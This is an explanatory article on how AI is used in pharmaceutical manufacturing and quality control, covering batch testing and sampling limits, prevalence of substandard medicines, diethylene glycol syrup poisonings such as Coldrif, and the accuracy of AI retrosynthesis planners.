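# AI in pharmaceutical manufacturing and the risk of substandard medicines

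## How a medicine's quality is checked, and where AI now takes part

Pharmaceutical manufacturing is the industrial production of medicines, from the chemical synthesis of an active ingredient (the substance that produces the treatment effect) to the packed tablet, vial or syrup. Governments license the factories and require them to follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules intended to make every batch meet its specification, the list of tests and limits that an ingredient or product must pass. Drug makers now use artificial intelligence to plan syntheses, estimate drug content from sensor readings, inspect finished units, and write and search factory documents. Some of these uses can raise quality, because a camera or sensor can examine far more tablets than a laboratory can, but the same software can also pass a batch that should have failed.

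The World Health Organization (WHO)'s *Definitions of Substandard and Falsified (SF) Medical Products* defines a substandard medicine as an authorised product that fails its quality standards, its specifications or both, and a falsified medicine as one that deliberately misrepresents its identity, composition or source. If a licensed factory ships weak tablets because a sensor read high, the tablets are substandard. Chalk tablets sold under another firm's logo are falsified, and so are tablets whose licensed manufacturer knowingly lies about what they contain. An AI error inside a licensed factory involves no deliberate misrepresentation, so the expected harm is substandard medicine. Prevalence figures often combine the two categories. WHO's *Substandard and falsified medical products* (2024), for example, gives a combined figure of at least 1 in 10 medicines in low- and middle-income countries.

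### One tablet, from reactor to release

The dose in a 5 mg tablet of warfarin, a common blood thinner, matters a good deal because too little leaves the patient at risk of clots and too much causes bleeding.

The active ingredient often comes from a separate chemical plant, sometimes in another country. Operators there join two smaller molecules, 4-hydroxycoumarin and benzalacetone, then purify, dry and mill the product. The plant's laboratory confirms the powder's identity, measures its purity and tests for known leftovers, including the two starting materials. When the drums arrive, the tablet maker tests identity again and may rely on the supplier's certificate for the other tests, provided it has checked that the supplier's results are reliable. A failure at this stage could be a mislabelled drum, which the identity test should catch, or an unexpected impurity. The impurity is harder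 to catch and may not appear on the certificate, because a laboratory mostly finds what its methods are designed to detect.

Next, operators weigh the warfarin and the excipients (the other ingredients, such as filler, disintegrant and lubricant) against a written recipe, and a second person or a connected scale checks each weight. The drug makes up only a few per cent of the mixture, so blending has to spread it evenly. Factory staff sample the blend at several points, and the laboratory compares the samples' drug content. A poor blend yields tablets that contain the wrong dose even though their weight is correct. Overmixing is also harmful because magnesium stearate, the usual lubricant, coats the particles and keeps water out, so the tablet dissolves too slowly.

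A rotary press then turns the powder into tablets, often at more than a hundred thousand an hour. Operators pull a few at set intervals to check weight, thickness and hardness, and many presses use force sensors to detect outliers and eject them. The press fills each die by volume, so if the powder packs more loosely as the run goes on, the tablets get lighter and the dose falls. Some tablets also come out chipped, cracked or specked, and people or cameras look for these defects before packing.

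Analysts in the quality control laboratory test a sample of the finished tablets for average drug content, impurities, speed of dissolution and variation from tablet to tablet. The variation test, which the main pharmacopoeias share, shows how small the samples are. The analyst measures ten tablets, takes the mean content m and the standard deviation s, both as percentages of the labelled dose, and computes an acceptance value:

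AV = |M − m| + 2.4s

M equals the mean if the mean lies between 98.5 and 101.5, and otherwise the nearer of those two limits. An AV of 15 or less passes. With a mean of 97 and a standard deviation of 4, the AV is 1.5 + 9.6 = 11.1, so the batch passes on ten tablets. If the AV is above 15, the analyst measures twenty more tablets and recalculates with a factor of 2.0, and no single tablet may then differ from M by more than 25 per cent. Besides the obvious failure of a result outside the limits, there is a subtler one in which an analyst blames a true bad result on the instrument and retests until a good one turns up.

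Quality assurance staff meanwhile read the batch record, the file in which operators enter every weight, time, temperature and signature. They look for gaps and for deviations (departures from the written process). Each significant deviation needs an investigation before the batch can be released. This step can fail when an investigation produces a tidy report that gives the wrong cause.

Batch release is the formal decision that a batch may be sold. In the European Union, a named expert called the Qualified Person certifies each batch. In the United States, the decision belongs to the quality unit, the people in a factory with authority to approve or reject materials, procedures and batches. *FDA official offers tips on leveraging AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Tina Kiang of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has applied that rule to AI, so that a model supplies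 an output, people decide, and the quality unit is responsible for the product. Release fails when someone approves a batch with a problem that people earlier in the process missed or didn't pass on.

### Why thirty tablets prove little

Most of the laboratory tests destroy the tablets, so the factory can test only a few. If a fraction p of the tablets in a batch is defective, the chance that a random sample of n tablets contains no defective one is (1 − p)ⁿ. If a batch of a million tablets has a defect rate of 1 per cent, ten thousand are defective, but a random sample of thirty has about a 74 per cent chance (0.99³⁰) of containing none of them. To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one defective tablet, the laboratory would need to test 299. At a defect rate of 0.1 per cent, it would need to test about 3,000.

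Sampling can perform worse in practice than the formula predicts, because the formula assumes that the analyst draws at random. If a blocked feeder spoils ten minutes of production, tablets made at other times will not show the defect. Even a larger sample will not reveal a contaminant that the specification does not test for.

This is why GMP puts so much weight on the process. Before routine sale, the manufacturer carries out process validation, which means gathering documented evidence that the process reliably yields product meeting its specification. Afterwards, it keeps materials, machines and settings within the validated ranges and uses the test of thirty tablets as confirmation. The limits of sampling are also the best argument for AI on the production line. A sensor that estimates drug content every few seconds, or a camera that photographs every tablet, avoids the sampling problem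 almost entirely. But a systematic error in the sensor's model then applies to all million tablets.

### The models and their errors

Four kinds of model matter most along this route, and they do quite different jobs.

A calibration model converts a sensor signal into a quality value. For example, a probe shines near-infrared light into the powder just before it enters the tablet press, and the drug and the filler absorb the light differently. Developers record the absorption spectra of blends whose drug content a laboratory has already measured, then fit a model that estimates drug content from a spectrum. Its accuracy depends on those laboratory measurements and on the range of powders they cover. Calibration models often form part of larger process models. IFPMA's *Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing* (2026), a paper from the research-based drug industry's international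 federation, describes "digital twins", which are models of a whole process or one step of it. A twin that controls the process carries more risk than one that only helps to schedule production runs.

An image classifier scores a photograph of a tablet or vial, and a threshold turns the score into "accept" or "reject". A route planner does retrosynthesis planning, which means working backwards from a target molecule to purchasable starting materials. Chemists use it long before the factory makes its first commercial batch, so a mistake that isn't caught during development is repeated in every batch. A large language model (LLM) generates text, and as an agent it can also use tools and carry out tasks. Its errors usually affect the medicine indirectly, by misleading people about the batch.

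PIC/S's *Annex 22*, the text of the draft EU rules on AI in medicine factories, also distinguishes static models, whose parameters are fixed, from dynamic models, which keep learning from new data while in use. Validation tests one version of a model, and a dynamic model may soon differ from the version tested. According to IFPMA, most models now used in manufacturing are "locked", meaning static. A static model can still become less accurate over time through drift, a change in inputs or equipment. For example, a new supplier's filler with a different particle size may be enough to make the model less accurate.

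A model is deterministic if identical inputs always give identical outputs, and probabilistic, in the draft's sense, if identical inputs may give different outputs. A deterministic model can still report a probability. An image classifier may report a 93 per cent probability of a crack, for example, and is deterministic if the same photograph gives 93 per cent every time. An LLM usually picks each next word partly at random, so the same question can get different answers even though the model's parameters are as fixed as the classifier's. The draft would exclude both dynamic models and LLMs from critical uses. Repeatability makes a model easier to test, but a deterministic model can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same error whenever it is given the same input.

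A false accept is a defective unit or batch that a test or model passes, and a false reject is a good one that it fails. In an invented example, a classifier inspects a million tablets, a thousand of them defective. It catches 98 per cent of the defective tablets (its sensitivity) and passes 99 per cent of the good ones (its specificity), so it passes 20 defective tablets and rejects 9,990 good ones. Its overall accuracy is 99.0 per cent. A classifier that accepted every tablet would be 99.9 per cent accurate while passing all thousand defective ones, so accuracy alone is close to useless here. Moving the classifier's threshold reduces one type of error but increases the other. The factory sees false rejects at once, as waste and delay, but ships the false accepts. IFPMA presents the reduction of false rejects as a main benefit of deep learning in visual inspection.

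### How far each use has spread

The public evidence on adoption consists of surveys, regulators' notes of their meetings with companies, and statements by companies with a commercial interest. The broadest official list is in the *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes for the network of EU medicines agencies. It collects the AI uses that companies have raised with regulators. The manufacturing entries cover process models and digital twins, automated visual inspection, maintenance forecasts and the analysis of cell therapies. A newer entry covers models that predict a product's stability without long-term stability data. Most of the tools are confidential, and the list is not presented as complete. Several entries read "used or explored", which could mean anything from daily use to an idea presented at a meeting.

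Surveys distinguish more clearly between AI in pilots and AI in use. Canzoneri, Heesakkers and colleagues (2025), in *Pharma 4.0*, report on a survey by the engineering society ISPE, which ran from late 2024 to early 2025 and typically draws about 400 responses. Of the 19 technologies it covered, AI and machine learning had the most pilot projects but relatively few implementations at any scale. In June 2026, the trade magazine Pharma Manufacturing reported the analytics firm GlobalData's view that AI in drug factories was still an emerging capability and that many companies were testing it in pilots. Indian Pharma Post's *AI moves from experimentation to enterprise tool across pharma value chain* (2026) reports a GlobalData survey that suggests wider use, with 34 per cent of 157 professionals having AI in place for specific functions and a further 25 per cent in pilots, but that survey covers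 the whole industry, including drug discovery and clinical trials.

Sensor-based process control has the longest history. The FDA issued its framework for it in 2004, but Canzoneri and colleagues say the first push "more or less failed" because managers treated it as a technical project rather than a strategic one. They say advanced analytics now runs at large scale. Eli Lilly is the clearest case of digital twins in use. Pharma Manufacturing reports that the company's twins have moved from pilots to production-scale tools, though the evidence is essentially a company statement. It describes using the twins to simulate scale-up, find bottlenecks and tune settings before a physical run, not to judge finished batches. Maintenance forecasting may be the most common use. Adam Cross of the software vendor Octave, writing in European Pharmaceutical Review, calls it "already widely deployed", but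 the survey figure in his article (65 per cent) counts companies that planned to invest in it.

Sources differ on how widely image classifiers are used. In the ISPE survey, image recognition was mostly in pilots and small-scale use. But Redmond's informal summary, *Pharma 4.0™ and Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, reports that regulators at an ISPE conference panel in December 2025 counted visual inspection among the routine uses of AI. The agencies did not vet the summary. Both accounts can be true if some plants run such systems daily and most have none. The EMA's list does not include route planners, perhaps because chemists choose a route long before regulators discuss a factory.

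Redmond describes fast adoption of LLMs for supporting documentation and summarising deviations. Mike Tomasco, chief digital officer of Fujifilm's contract manufacturing arm, said in November 2026 that a model there searches roughly two decades of records and suggests root causes, and that staff investigate these, check the evidence and close the case. As Health Data Management's *Fujifilm uses AI to help investigate manufacturing deviations* (2026) points out, Tomasco gave no error rate for the suggestions and no measured saving in time, so his statement establishes that the tool is in use but reveals little about how well it works.

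AI seems to have advanced least in the release decision. The regulators on the December 2025 panel had not yet inspected any high-risk AI in batch release. In a 2025 survey of supply-chain leaders by the conference organiser WBR, 48 per cent named "digital quality control and batch release" among their investments, but that category could include ordinary electronic records. None of the respondents relied on AI alone for decisions.

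## How substandard medicines arise and how common they are

Factories made substandard medicines long before they used AI, and inspectors know the main ways a medicine fails. Judging whether AI raises or lowers the risk requires knowing what those failures are, how often they occur and which checks stop them.

### What goes wrong, and what it does to patients

The failure researchers measure most often is too little active ingredient. It can come from the weighing, blending and pressing errors already described, or from a manufacturer that skimps on the most expensive component. A patient can take every dose on time and stay ill, and the doctor may wrongly blame the diagnosis. Weak antibiotics and antimalarials also harm other people by helping resistance spread. A weak dose kills the most sensitive microbes and spares the hardier ones, which then multiply with less competition. A tablet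 with no drug in it leaves the patient untreated but does not favour resistant microbes in this way. Ozawa, Chen and colleagues (2022) therefore rate medicines with too little active ingredient as worse for resistance than medicines with none in *Characterizing Medicine Quality by Active Pharmaceutical Ingredient Levels*.

Too much active ingredient is most dangerous in drugs whose effective and harmful doses are close together, such as warfarin and many cancer medicines. If the ingredients are blended unevenly, some tablets may contain 70 per cent of the labelled dose and others in the same batch 130 per cent. A laboratory that grinds twenty tablets together and tests the powder will miss this variation, because the average will be close to 100 per cent.

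A tablet can also contain the right dose but release it too slowly, so that part of the drug leaves the gut unabsorbed and the patient effectively gets too little. A content test cannot detect this, because the analyst dissolves the whole tablet before measuring the drug. A dissolution test can, because it measures how much drug the tablet releases in a stirred bath over a set time.

Some medicines leave the factory in good order and deteriorate afterwards, as heat, moisture or light breaks down the active ingredient. Oxytocin, an injection that controls bleeding after childbirth, loses strength outside the refrigerator, and a woman who receives a spoiled dose can bleed to death. *Rapid screening of ethylene glycol and diethylene glycol in raw materials*, a paper on cheap chemical tests, gives poor manufacturing and bad storage as the two sources of substandard products. Better factory testing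 can do little to prevent the damage caused by bad storage.

Toxic impurities usually arise during chemical synthesis, when a side reaction or an impure reagent leaves traces of a harmful substance in the active ingredient. In 2018, for example, nitrosamines, which are probable carcinogens, were found in the blood-pressure drug valsartan. The contaminated tablets work normally, so the patient notices nothing. Any resulting cancer would appear years later, when nobody could trace it to a batch.

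A contaminated excipient can kill within days, mostly because syrups contain so much solvent. Microbes are most dangerous in injections, which bypass the skin and the gut. In 2012, mould in steroid injections from one Massachusetts compounding pharmacy caused a meningitis outbreak that killed more than 60 people in the United States.

### What the surveys found

Most prevalence figures come from reviews that pool surveys in which researchers collected and tested medicines from shops, clinics and warehouses. The estimate that 1 in 10 drugs is falsified or substandard comes from WHO's *A study on the public health and socioeconomic impact* (2017), which drew on 100 papers from 88 countries, according to The Center for Biosimilars' *WHO 1 in 10 drugs is falsified or substandard*. In *Prevalence and Estimated Economic Burden of Substandard and Falsified Medicines*, Ozawa, Evans and colleagues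 (2018) found 265 surveys from low- and middle-income countries but pooled only 96. They left out surveys with fewer than 50 samples, surveys that did not adequately describe their methods, and data from official laboratories that tested only suspect products. Ozawa and colleagues extended that work in a 2022 review, which sorted the failed samples by how much active ingredient they contained.

| Review | Surveys pooled | Samples | Share that failed (95% confidence interval) |
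|---|---|---|---|
| WHO, 2017 | 100 | about 48,000 | 10.5% |
| Ozawa and colleagues, 2018 | 96 | 67,839 | 13.6% (11.0–16.3) |
| Ozawa and colleagues, 2022 | 130 | 95,520 | 12.4% (10.2–14.6) |

The three percentages in the last column do not establish a trend, because they are based on many of the same surveys, which the reviewers weighted differently. The surveys overlap because the later reviews searched the reference lists of earlier ones.

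Failure rates also vary widely by region and type of drug. In the 2022 review, the rate was 18.9 per cent in Africa and 10.2 per cent in Asia. It was 19.7 per cent for antimalarials, 20.5 per cent for blood-pressure drugs and 10.7 per cent for antibiotics. Drugs that make the womb contract, such as oxytocin, failed in 46.6 per cent of samples, though this figure comes from few surveys. Painkillers had a similar average, but the confidence interval, from 1.9 to 91.7 per cent, is too wide for the estimate to be useful. HIV drugs had the lowest rate, 3.4 per cent, perhaps because international donors buy many of them from manufacturers they have vetted. Ozawa and colleagues do not name cancer medicines among their drug classes, although too high or too low a dose can seriously harm a cancer patient.

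Of the samples that failed some test, 13.8 per cent contained less than half the labelled amount of active ingredient. Ozawa and colleagues treat those as probably falsified, which leaves about six in seven as probably substandard. The rule is a rough proxy, because a criminal may put in the full dose to avoid complaints, a licensed factory may leave the drug out by accident, and many surveys gave no exact content for each sample. Still, the typical failed sample seems to be a genuine manufacturer's product that misses its specification, which is the kind of failure that software inside a licensed factory could prevent or cause.

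Official figures from 2025 are consistent with this but cannot replace a survey. India's national drug regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation (CDSCO), publishes monthly lists of batches that failed laboratory tests, such as its *Not of Standard Quality Alert for the Month of June 2025* (2025). For October 2025, South First's *After Coldrif October testing reports reveal two more cough syrups failed* counts 211 substandard products and five "spurious" ones, an Indian legal term that overlaps with falsified. Without the number of samples that passed, we cannot tell whether the 211 reflects a high failure rate or more extensive testing.

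### Why the percentages are soft

The best sampling method is to list the outlets in an area, draw some at random and send in a buyer who poses as an ordinary customer. Many researchers instead used convenience sampling, visiting whichever outlets were easy to reach. This can make substandard medicines seem rarer than they are if researchers pick busy city pharmacies with good stock, or more common if they pick market stalls that already look suspicious.

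The 2018 review by Ozawa and colleagues includes two surveys of antimalarials in Myanmar, published in 2016 and 2017. In the first, 23.5 per cent of 51 samples failed, compared with 0.7 per cent of 153 in the second. The researchers in the first survey sampled at random and ran dissolution tests. Those in the second used a convenience sample and measured drug content, with no dissolution test on record. The quality of Myanmar's antimalarials can hardly have changed thirtyfold in a year, so most of the difference must come from where the researchers bought the drugs, what they tested and chance variation in a small sample.

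Test methods vary just as much. Some teams used high-performance liquid chromatography, which separates the ingredients and measures each one precisely. Others used the Minilab, a portable kit that detects gross errors in content but can miss a tablet containing 85 per cent of its labelled dose. Definitions of failure also vary. The 2018 review has two entries by the same lead researcher, each covering the same 18 countries and 1,437 antibiotic samples, but with failure rates of 4.95 and 9.88 per cent. These are probably the same samples, counted twice under different definitions. The higher rate matches the share of samples with less than 80 per cent of the labelled drug.

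In the 2022 review, Ozawa and colleagues calculated an I² statistic of 99.92 per cent, which means that chance explains almost none of the variation between surveys. They also found signs of publication bias, and surveys with fewer samples tended to report higher failure rates. Small surveys that found nothing wrong may not have been published.

Another weakness is that the estimate combines substandard products, which call for better manufacturing and storage, with falsified ones, which call for policing. Most surveys would also have missed poisons, since only three of the 19 antibiotic surveys in the 2018 review clearly tested for anything besides the active ingredient. A syrup with the right amount of paracetamol and a lethal solvent would have passed the tests in most of the others. One in ten is a reasonable order-of-magnitude estimate for low- and middle-income countries as a group,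 but a poor guide to any single country or drug.

Comparing figures from different reviews can exaggerate regional differences. In the 2018 review, Africa's rate was 18.7 per cent, a little over a third higher than the average of 13.6 per cent for low- and middle-income countries. Health Policy Watch's *WHO delays falsified medicine mechanism reform amid health crisis* describes the African rate as nearly double the average, which is true only if the average is WHO's 1 in 10.

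### Deaths that nobody counted

Estimates of deaths from poor-quality medicines come from models. Doctors rarely test the medicine after a child dies of pneumonia, so modellers multiply the number of patients by the assumed share of bad medicines and by the assumed effect of taking one.

For the 2017 WHO study, a team at the University of Edinburgh assumed that 10 per cent of antibiotics were substandard or falsified and calculated the resulting deaths from childhood pneumonia. NDTV reports that the estimate was up to 72,000 deaths a year if the bad antibiotics had reduced activity and 169,000 if they had none. Later data make the higher figure hard to believe. In the 2022 review, 10.7 per cent of antibiotic samples failed a test, but only 1.6 per cent contained less than half their active ingredient, so most bad antibiotics have some activity.

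The malaria model, from the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine, is just as sensitive to its inputs. Infection Control Today gives its main result as 116,000 additional deaths a year in sub-Saharan Africa, with a range from 64,000 to 158,000, based on data from the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a health charity. With data from the *World Malaria Report*, the figure was 31,000, according to The Center for Biosimilars. In 2023 the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) published an estimate of 267,000, which Health Policy Watch attributes to falsified antimalarials alone. For the UNODC estimate to be right, bad medicines would have to account for more than two-fifths of the roughly 600,000 malaria deaths worldwide each year.

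WHO warned in 2017 that its estimates only indicated the scale of the problem, and described the study as "intended to be an advocacy document". Its estimate that US$30.5 billion a year is spent on substandard and falsified products needs the same caution. Applying the 10 per cent failure rate to yearly medicine sales of nearly $300 billion gives a figure of about that size, but this assumes that bad products make up the same share of spending as of samples. NDTV calls this a trade in "fake medicines", although most of it would be the ordinary output of real manufacturers.

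### Ninety years of poisoned syrup

Poisoned syrups are different because their victims can be counted. The poison, diethylene glycol (DEG), is an industrial solvent used in brake fluid and antifreeze. It is clear, odourless and sweet, much like propylene glycol and glycerine, which manufacturers use as harmless bases for syrups. The body converts DEG into diglycolic acid, which destroys the kidney's tubules. According to *Protective factors against acute kidney injury in children*, a study of the outbreak in The Gambia, the fatality rate among poisoned children often exceeds 70 per cent. The early symptoms resemble those of the illness the child already had, so parents may keep giving the syrup.

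The first mass poisoning from diethylene glycol (DEG) happened in the United States in 1937, when a company used it to dissolve sulfanilamide, a new antibacterial drug. The mixture killed 105 people in four weeks and led Congress to require safety checks before a drug goes on sale. UNODC and WHO's *Contaminated Medicines and Integrity of the Pharmaceutical Excipients Supply Chain* (2025) counts at least 25 incidents from 1937 onward and more than 1,300 reported deaths from DEG and its close relative ethylene glycol. The report's incident tables add up to nearly 1,500 deaths, and a few entries concern products other than medicines, such as beer and toothpaste. The deadliest incidents were in Bangladesh in 1990–92 (339 deaths), Panama in 2006 (291) and Indonesia in 2022 (200).

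Traces of DEG form when chemical plants make propylene glycol, and the usual legal limit of 0.10 per cent, or 1,000 parts per million, allows for that. One excipient manufacturer told UNODC and WHO that its levels were about 80 parts per million. Lethal syrups contain hundreds of times the limit, which suggests that someone diluted or replaced the proper solvent. Price is the usual motive. The price of propylene glycol roughly doubled during the pandemic, but poisonings also occurred in years without such a rise. By February 2025, DEG cost almost as much as pharmaceutical-grade propylene glycol, while ethylene glycol was far cheaper and had become the more common contaminant.

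The Haitian case of 1995–96 shows how a poisonous ingredient can be sold with credible paperwork. A trader in China shipped 72 drums labelled as glycerine to Rotterdam, to fill an order that had passed through a German trading company, a Dutch broker, a second German firm and a Haitian agent. The first German company replaced the Chinese manufacturer's name with its own on the certificate of analysis, which reports an ingredient's test results. A Haitian medicine maker bought 62 of the drums, tested none of them and produced up to 15,000 bottles of children's paracetamol syrup. About 100 children died. Investigators found nothing wrong with the syrup's propylene glycol, which they had suspected first, but the one remaining drum of glycerine was 24 per cent diethylene glycol (DEG), which is poisonous.

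Such drums are still on sale. In March 2025, *Contaminated Propylene Glycol (Batch # YFO1210911)* (2025), an alert from Pakistan's drug regulator, DRAP, warned manufacturers about a batch that a seller had marketed through a Facebook page, and called it a falsified excipient. If a licensed factory buys such a drum in good faith and makes syrup from it without running the test, the syrup is substandard, even though the cause is a falsified ingredient.

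Four incidents of diethylene glycol (DEG) poisoning since 2022, in The Gambia, Indonesia, Uzbekistan and Cameroon, killed 346 people. It is hard to tell whether DEG poisoning has become more common, because WHO's alerts and a cheaper test also led more countries to look for it. Doctors tend to notice an outbreak when one hospital sees several children with kidney failure. If a distributor spreads the same batch thinly across a country, doctors at each hospital may see only one case and suspect nothing.

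### Coldrif, from drum to recall

The best-documented recent case is Coldrif, a children's cold syrup from Sresan Pharmaceutical, a small manufacturer near Chennai in Tamil Nadu, India. *Safety lapses, weak oversight* (2025), a Reuters investigation in The Kathmandu Post, traces the syrup's solvent. According to its certificate of analysis, the solvent began as propylene glycol from the South Korean manufacturer SK picglobal, which exported it in a sealed 215 kg barrel. An Indian distributor sold it to Jinkushal Aroma, a small firm that blends fragrances for detergents, whose owner broke the seals and repacked it. On 25 March 2025, Sunrise Biotech, a local chemicals trader, bought some and delivered 50 kg to Sresan the same day, in two containers without tamper-proof seals.

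Neither trader had a licence to handle pharmaceutical ingredients. Both owners said they did not handle DEG and did not know the solvent would go into medicine. Three state officials told Reuters they believed the contamination could have happened around the time of supply, but Reuters could not establish how it happened or who was responsible. An SK picglobal spokesperson said the certificate appeared authentic. If so, it described the liquid in the sealed barrel and was not evidence of what was in the two containers that reached the factory.

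*Inside Coldrif Scandal* (Patel, 2025) reports that Sresan made the batch, SR-13, in May 2025. It is less clear what the company tested before release. *Toxic Cough Syrup, Weak Oversight* (Bukhari, 2025) cites an Indian press report that mandatory quality tests were absent at the factory. State inspectors also recorded "falsification of data", which would have made even a complete batch record unreliable, though they did not link particular violations to the deaths. The syrup was on sale for months, and despite the gaps in the evidence, it is a strong inference that nobody tested the solvent or the finished syrup for DEG, or that somebody ignored the result.

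Children in the states of Madhya Pradesh and Rajasthan were dying by September, and on 30 September WHO learned of clusters of acute illness and child deaths. South First's *Leaking equipment and non-pharma materials* (2025) gives the official timeline of the next few days. At 3.37 pm on 1 October, Madhya Pradesh alerted Tamil Nadu's drug regulator, whose inspectors began investigating at 4 pm. They recorded 39 critical and 325 major violations. On 3 October the state laboratory confirmed DEG in SR-13. The regulator halted production, told its inspectors to freeze stocks and sent recall notices to Odisha and Puducherry, where Sresan had also shipped the syrup. Four other Sresan syrups passed their tests.

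CDSCO reported the contamination to WHO on 8 October, and WHO issued a global warning five days later. WHO's *Medical Product Alert N°5/2025* (2025) lists batches of three syrups, Coldrif, Respifresh TR and ReLife, each from a different manufacturer. It classes all of them as substandard. According to CDSCO, as cited in the alert, none had been exported.

The Tamil Nadu laboratory measured 48.6 per cent DEG by weight per volume, or 48.6 grams per 100 millilitres. A second state laboratory found 46.28 per cent, according to Khaleej Times (2025). The first result is 486 times the limit of 0.1 per cent. A 5 ml spoonful contained about 2.4 grams of DEG, when the limit would allow about 5 milligrams. A trace impurity in the solvent could not explain this, because even if the syrup had been made entirely of the contaminated solvent, that solvent would have had to be nearly half DEG.

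Published death counts differ mainly because they come from different dates. Sobhan (2025), in *India*, reported at least nine deaths on 5 October 2025, and Khaleej Times reported 14 a day later. The count reached at least 20 on 9 October in South First, 22 on 15 October in Bukhari and 24 on 21 November in The Kathmandu Post. The counts in reports of the court cases a year later do not rise steadily over time. Hindustan Times' *SC rejects bail plea of doctor accused of prescribing cough syrup* (2026) gives 26 deaths in November 2026. In December, Kumar (2026), reporting in Hindi for the newspaper Jagran on the court's refusal of bail to Sresan's owner, gives 25, and Pahwa (2026), in *MP High Court Denies Bail To Medicine Manufacturer In Coldrif Cough Syrup*, gives an alleged 30. "At least 24" is the safest figure, since all the later counts exceed it.

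### The test that was missing

None of these failures involved AI. People bought the solvent, accepted the paperwork and released the syrup. But the cases show which check would have stopped the poison.

WHO's manufacturing guidelines call for an identity test on a sample from every container of an ingredient. A factory may test fewer containers if it has validated that approach, for example for sealed drums that come directly from a reliable manufacturer it audits. Solvent from a broker would rarely qualify. For propylene glycol, glycerine and sorbitol, UNODC and WHO recommend that the identity test always include DEG and ethylene glycol. The precise method, gas chromatography with mass spectrometry, needs equipment that small manufacturers often lack. In 2023 WHO published a cheaper screening method, thin-layer chromatography, which separates the chemicals in a drop of sample as they travel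 up a coated plate. It detects the two glycols down to 0.20 per cent, so it cannot prove that a solvent meets the 0.10 per cent limit, but it would easily have detected the 24 per cent contamination in Haiti or the 48.6 per cent in Coldrif.

Factories in rich countries also neglect this test. In its letter *Dynamic Blending Specialists Inc* (2025), the FDA reprimanded an American manufacturer for failing to test each shipment of glycerine properly. Smaller breaches also continue in India. South First's *After Madhya Pradesh cough syrup deaths* (2025) reports that routine checks found two batches of children's paracetamol syrup from Chennai with nearly four times the permitted level of ethylene glycol.

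DEG contamination also differs from the tablet defects that AI sensors and cameras are most useful for detecting. Small samples miss rare defects, but DEG dissolves through the whole batch, so testing one bottle of Coldrif for it would have been enough to detect it. Measuring the paracetamol content of more bottles, however quickly or accurately, would not have helped without a test for DEG.

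## AI-designed synthesis routes and the impurities they can leave

Testing a solvent for diethylene glycol is easy once somebody decides to do it, because chemists know what to look for. A new synthesis route for an active ingredient can leave an impurity that nobody expects, and there may be no test for it. Chemists now use AI to find such routes, and the software improved a great deal in 2026. Its developers mostly measure whether a route would produce the right molecule. Hardly anyone has measured how well the software predicts impurities of a few parts per million.

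### Working backwards from the medicine

Retrosynthesis planning starts from the finished molecule. A model proposes a reaction that could be the last step, which determines the molecules needed for that step. For warfarin, it might propose joining 4-hydroxycoumarin and benzalacetone, as the chemical plant described earlier does. If suppliers sell both, the route is complete after one step. Otherwise, the software treats each missing molecule as a new target and runs the model again, until a chemist can buy every starting material.

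*Higher-Level Strategies for Computer-Aided Retrosynthesis* traces the automation of retrosynthesis to the chemist E. J. Corey in the 1960s, and explains that the number of possible routes grows rapidly as they get longer. With 15 plausible reactions at each step, a six-step route has 15⁶, or about 11 million, possible sequences. A search procedure therefore decides which branches to extend. One common method, Monte Carlo tree search, samples many partial routes and returns more often to those that have done well. Another, Retro\*, extends the branch with the lowest estimated total cost.

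A score then ranks the finished routes. *ReTRACE* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a score that is by default 70 per cent feasibility, 15 per cent cost and 15 per cent "greenness", none of which covers impurities. A classifier trained on known reactions rates the feasibility of each step, and the worst step counts extra. Cost depends on the number of steps, the price and availability of the starting materials, and how much simpler those materials are than the target. Greenness combines the share of the input atoms that end up in the product, a rating of the solvents and a search for hazardous reagents.

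Planners also differ in how they propose reactions. A template-based model applies rules extracted from known reactions, such as "an acid and an amine can form an amide". A chemist can trace each proposal to a precedent, but the model cannot go beyond its library of rules. A template-free model learns directly from reaction records to turn a product into its precursors, as translation software turns one language into another. It can propose chemistry that no template covers, but it sometimes proposes molecules that cannot exist. Some commercial planners combine methods. Synthia, for example, uses both expert-written rules and machine learning, according to *Computer-Aided Retrosynthesis for Greener and Optimal Total Synthesis of a Helicase-Primase Inhibitor*.

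LLM-based planners use a general language model to set the strategy and usually give it specialised tools. *DeepRetro* (2025) tries templates first and uses an LLM only if they fail, then checks the LLM's proposals for validity, stability and hallucination. In ReTRACE, the LLM calls five specialised models and uses the route's scores to revise a weak step. When Xie and colleagues removed the specialised models, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the LLM, the share of targets whose top route passed a chemical check fell from 70 to 42 per cent.

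### A route on paper and a route in the flask

Researchers have traditionally counted a target as "solved" if every branch of the planned route ends in purchasable materials. *Procrustean Bed for AI-Driven Retrosynthesis* (2025) calls this "a purely topological check" because it doesn't test whether the reactions work. Using a stricter version of that measure, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Rachel*, found complete routes for 111 of 120 targets with GPT-5.5. They then gave the steps to two other models that predict reaction products. Both models listed the intended product among their top ten predictions for 57 per cent of the steps. The figure was only 72 per cent for reference routes taken from patents, so this check is rather unreliable.

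Xie and colleagues tried to measure chemical soundness separately. In their audit, software first checks for broken structures, and then a fixed LLM judges every step. If the LLM rejects a step, it must argue that the step is sound before the rejection counts. The table gives the results for 30 drugs that the FDA approved between 2020 and 2024.

| Planner | Targets with a route | Targets whose top route passed the audit |
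|---|---|---|
| Retro\* (classical search) | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol, writing routes directly | 100% | 30.0% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 76.7% |
| ReTRACE with GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% | 96.7% |

The newest model finds routes that pass an audit of their chemistry almost as often as it finds any route at all. A chemist who reviewed 59 of the routes agreed with the audit on 57, but the chemist could see the audit's verdicts, and the routes covered only six targets. Only routes that fail the audit are checked again, so routes passed by mistake are not corrected.

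*SureRoute* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a report from the company XtalPi on its own planner. Human chemists examined the top proposal from XtalPi's planner and from other models for a single step towards each of 350 real industrial molecules. They found competing reactions or an implausible mechanism in 14 to 20 per cent of proposals from specialised models, 19 to 27 per cent from three LLMs older than GPT-6.2 Astra, and 4.6 per cent from XtalPi's system, which adds a rule-based checker. One unsound step can make a whole route fail, so the risk grows with each step. If 15 per cent of steps are unsound and the errors are independent, a five-step route has a 44 per cent chance (0.85⁵) of being sound throughout. If 4.6 per cent are unsound, the chance is 79 per cent.

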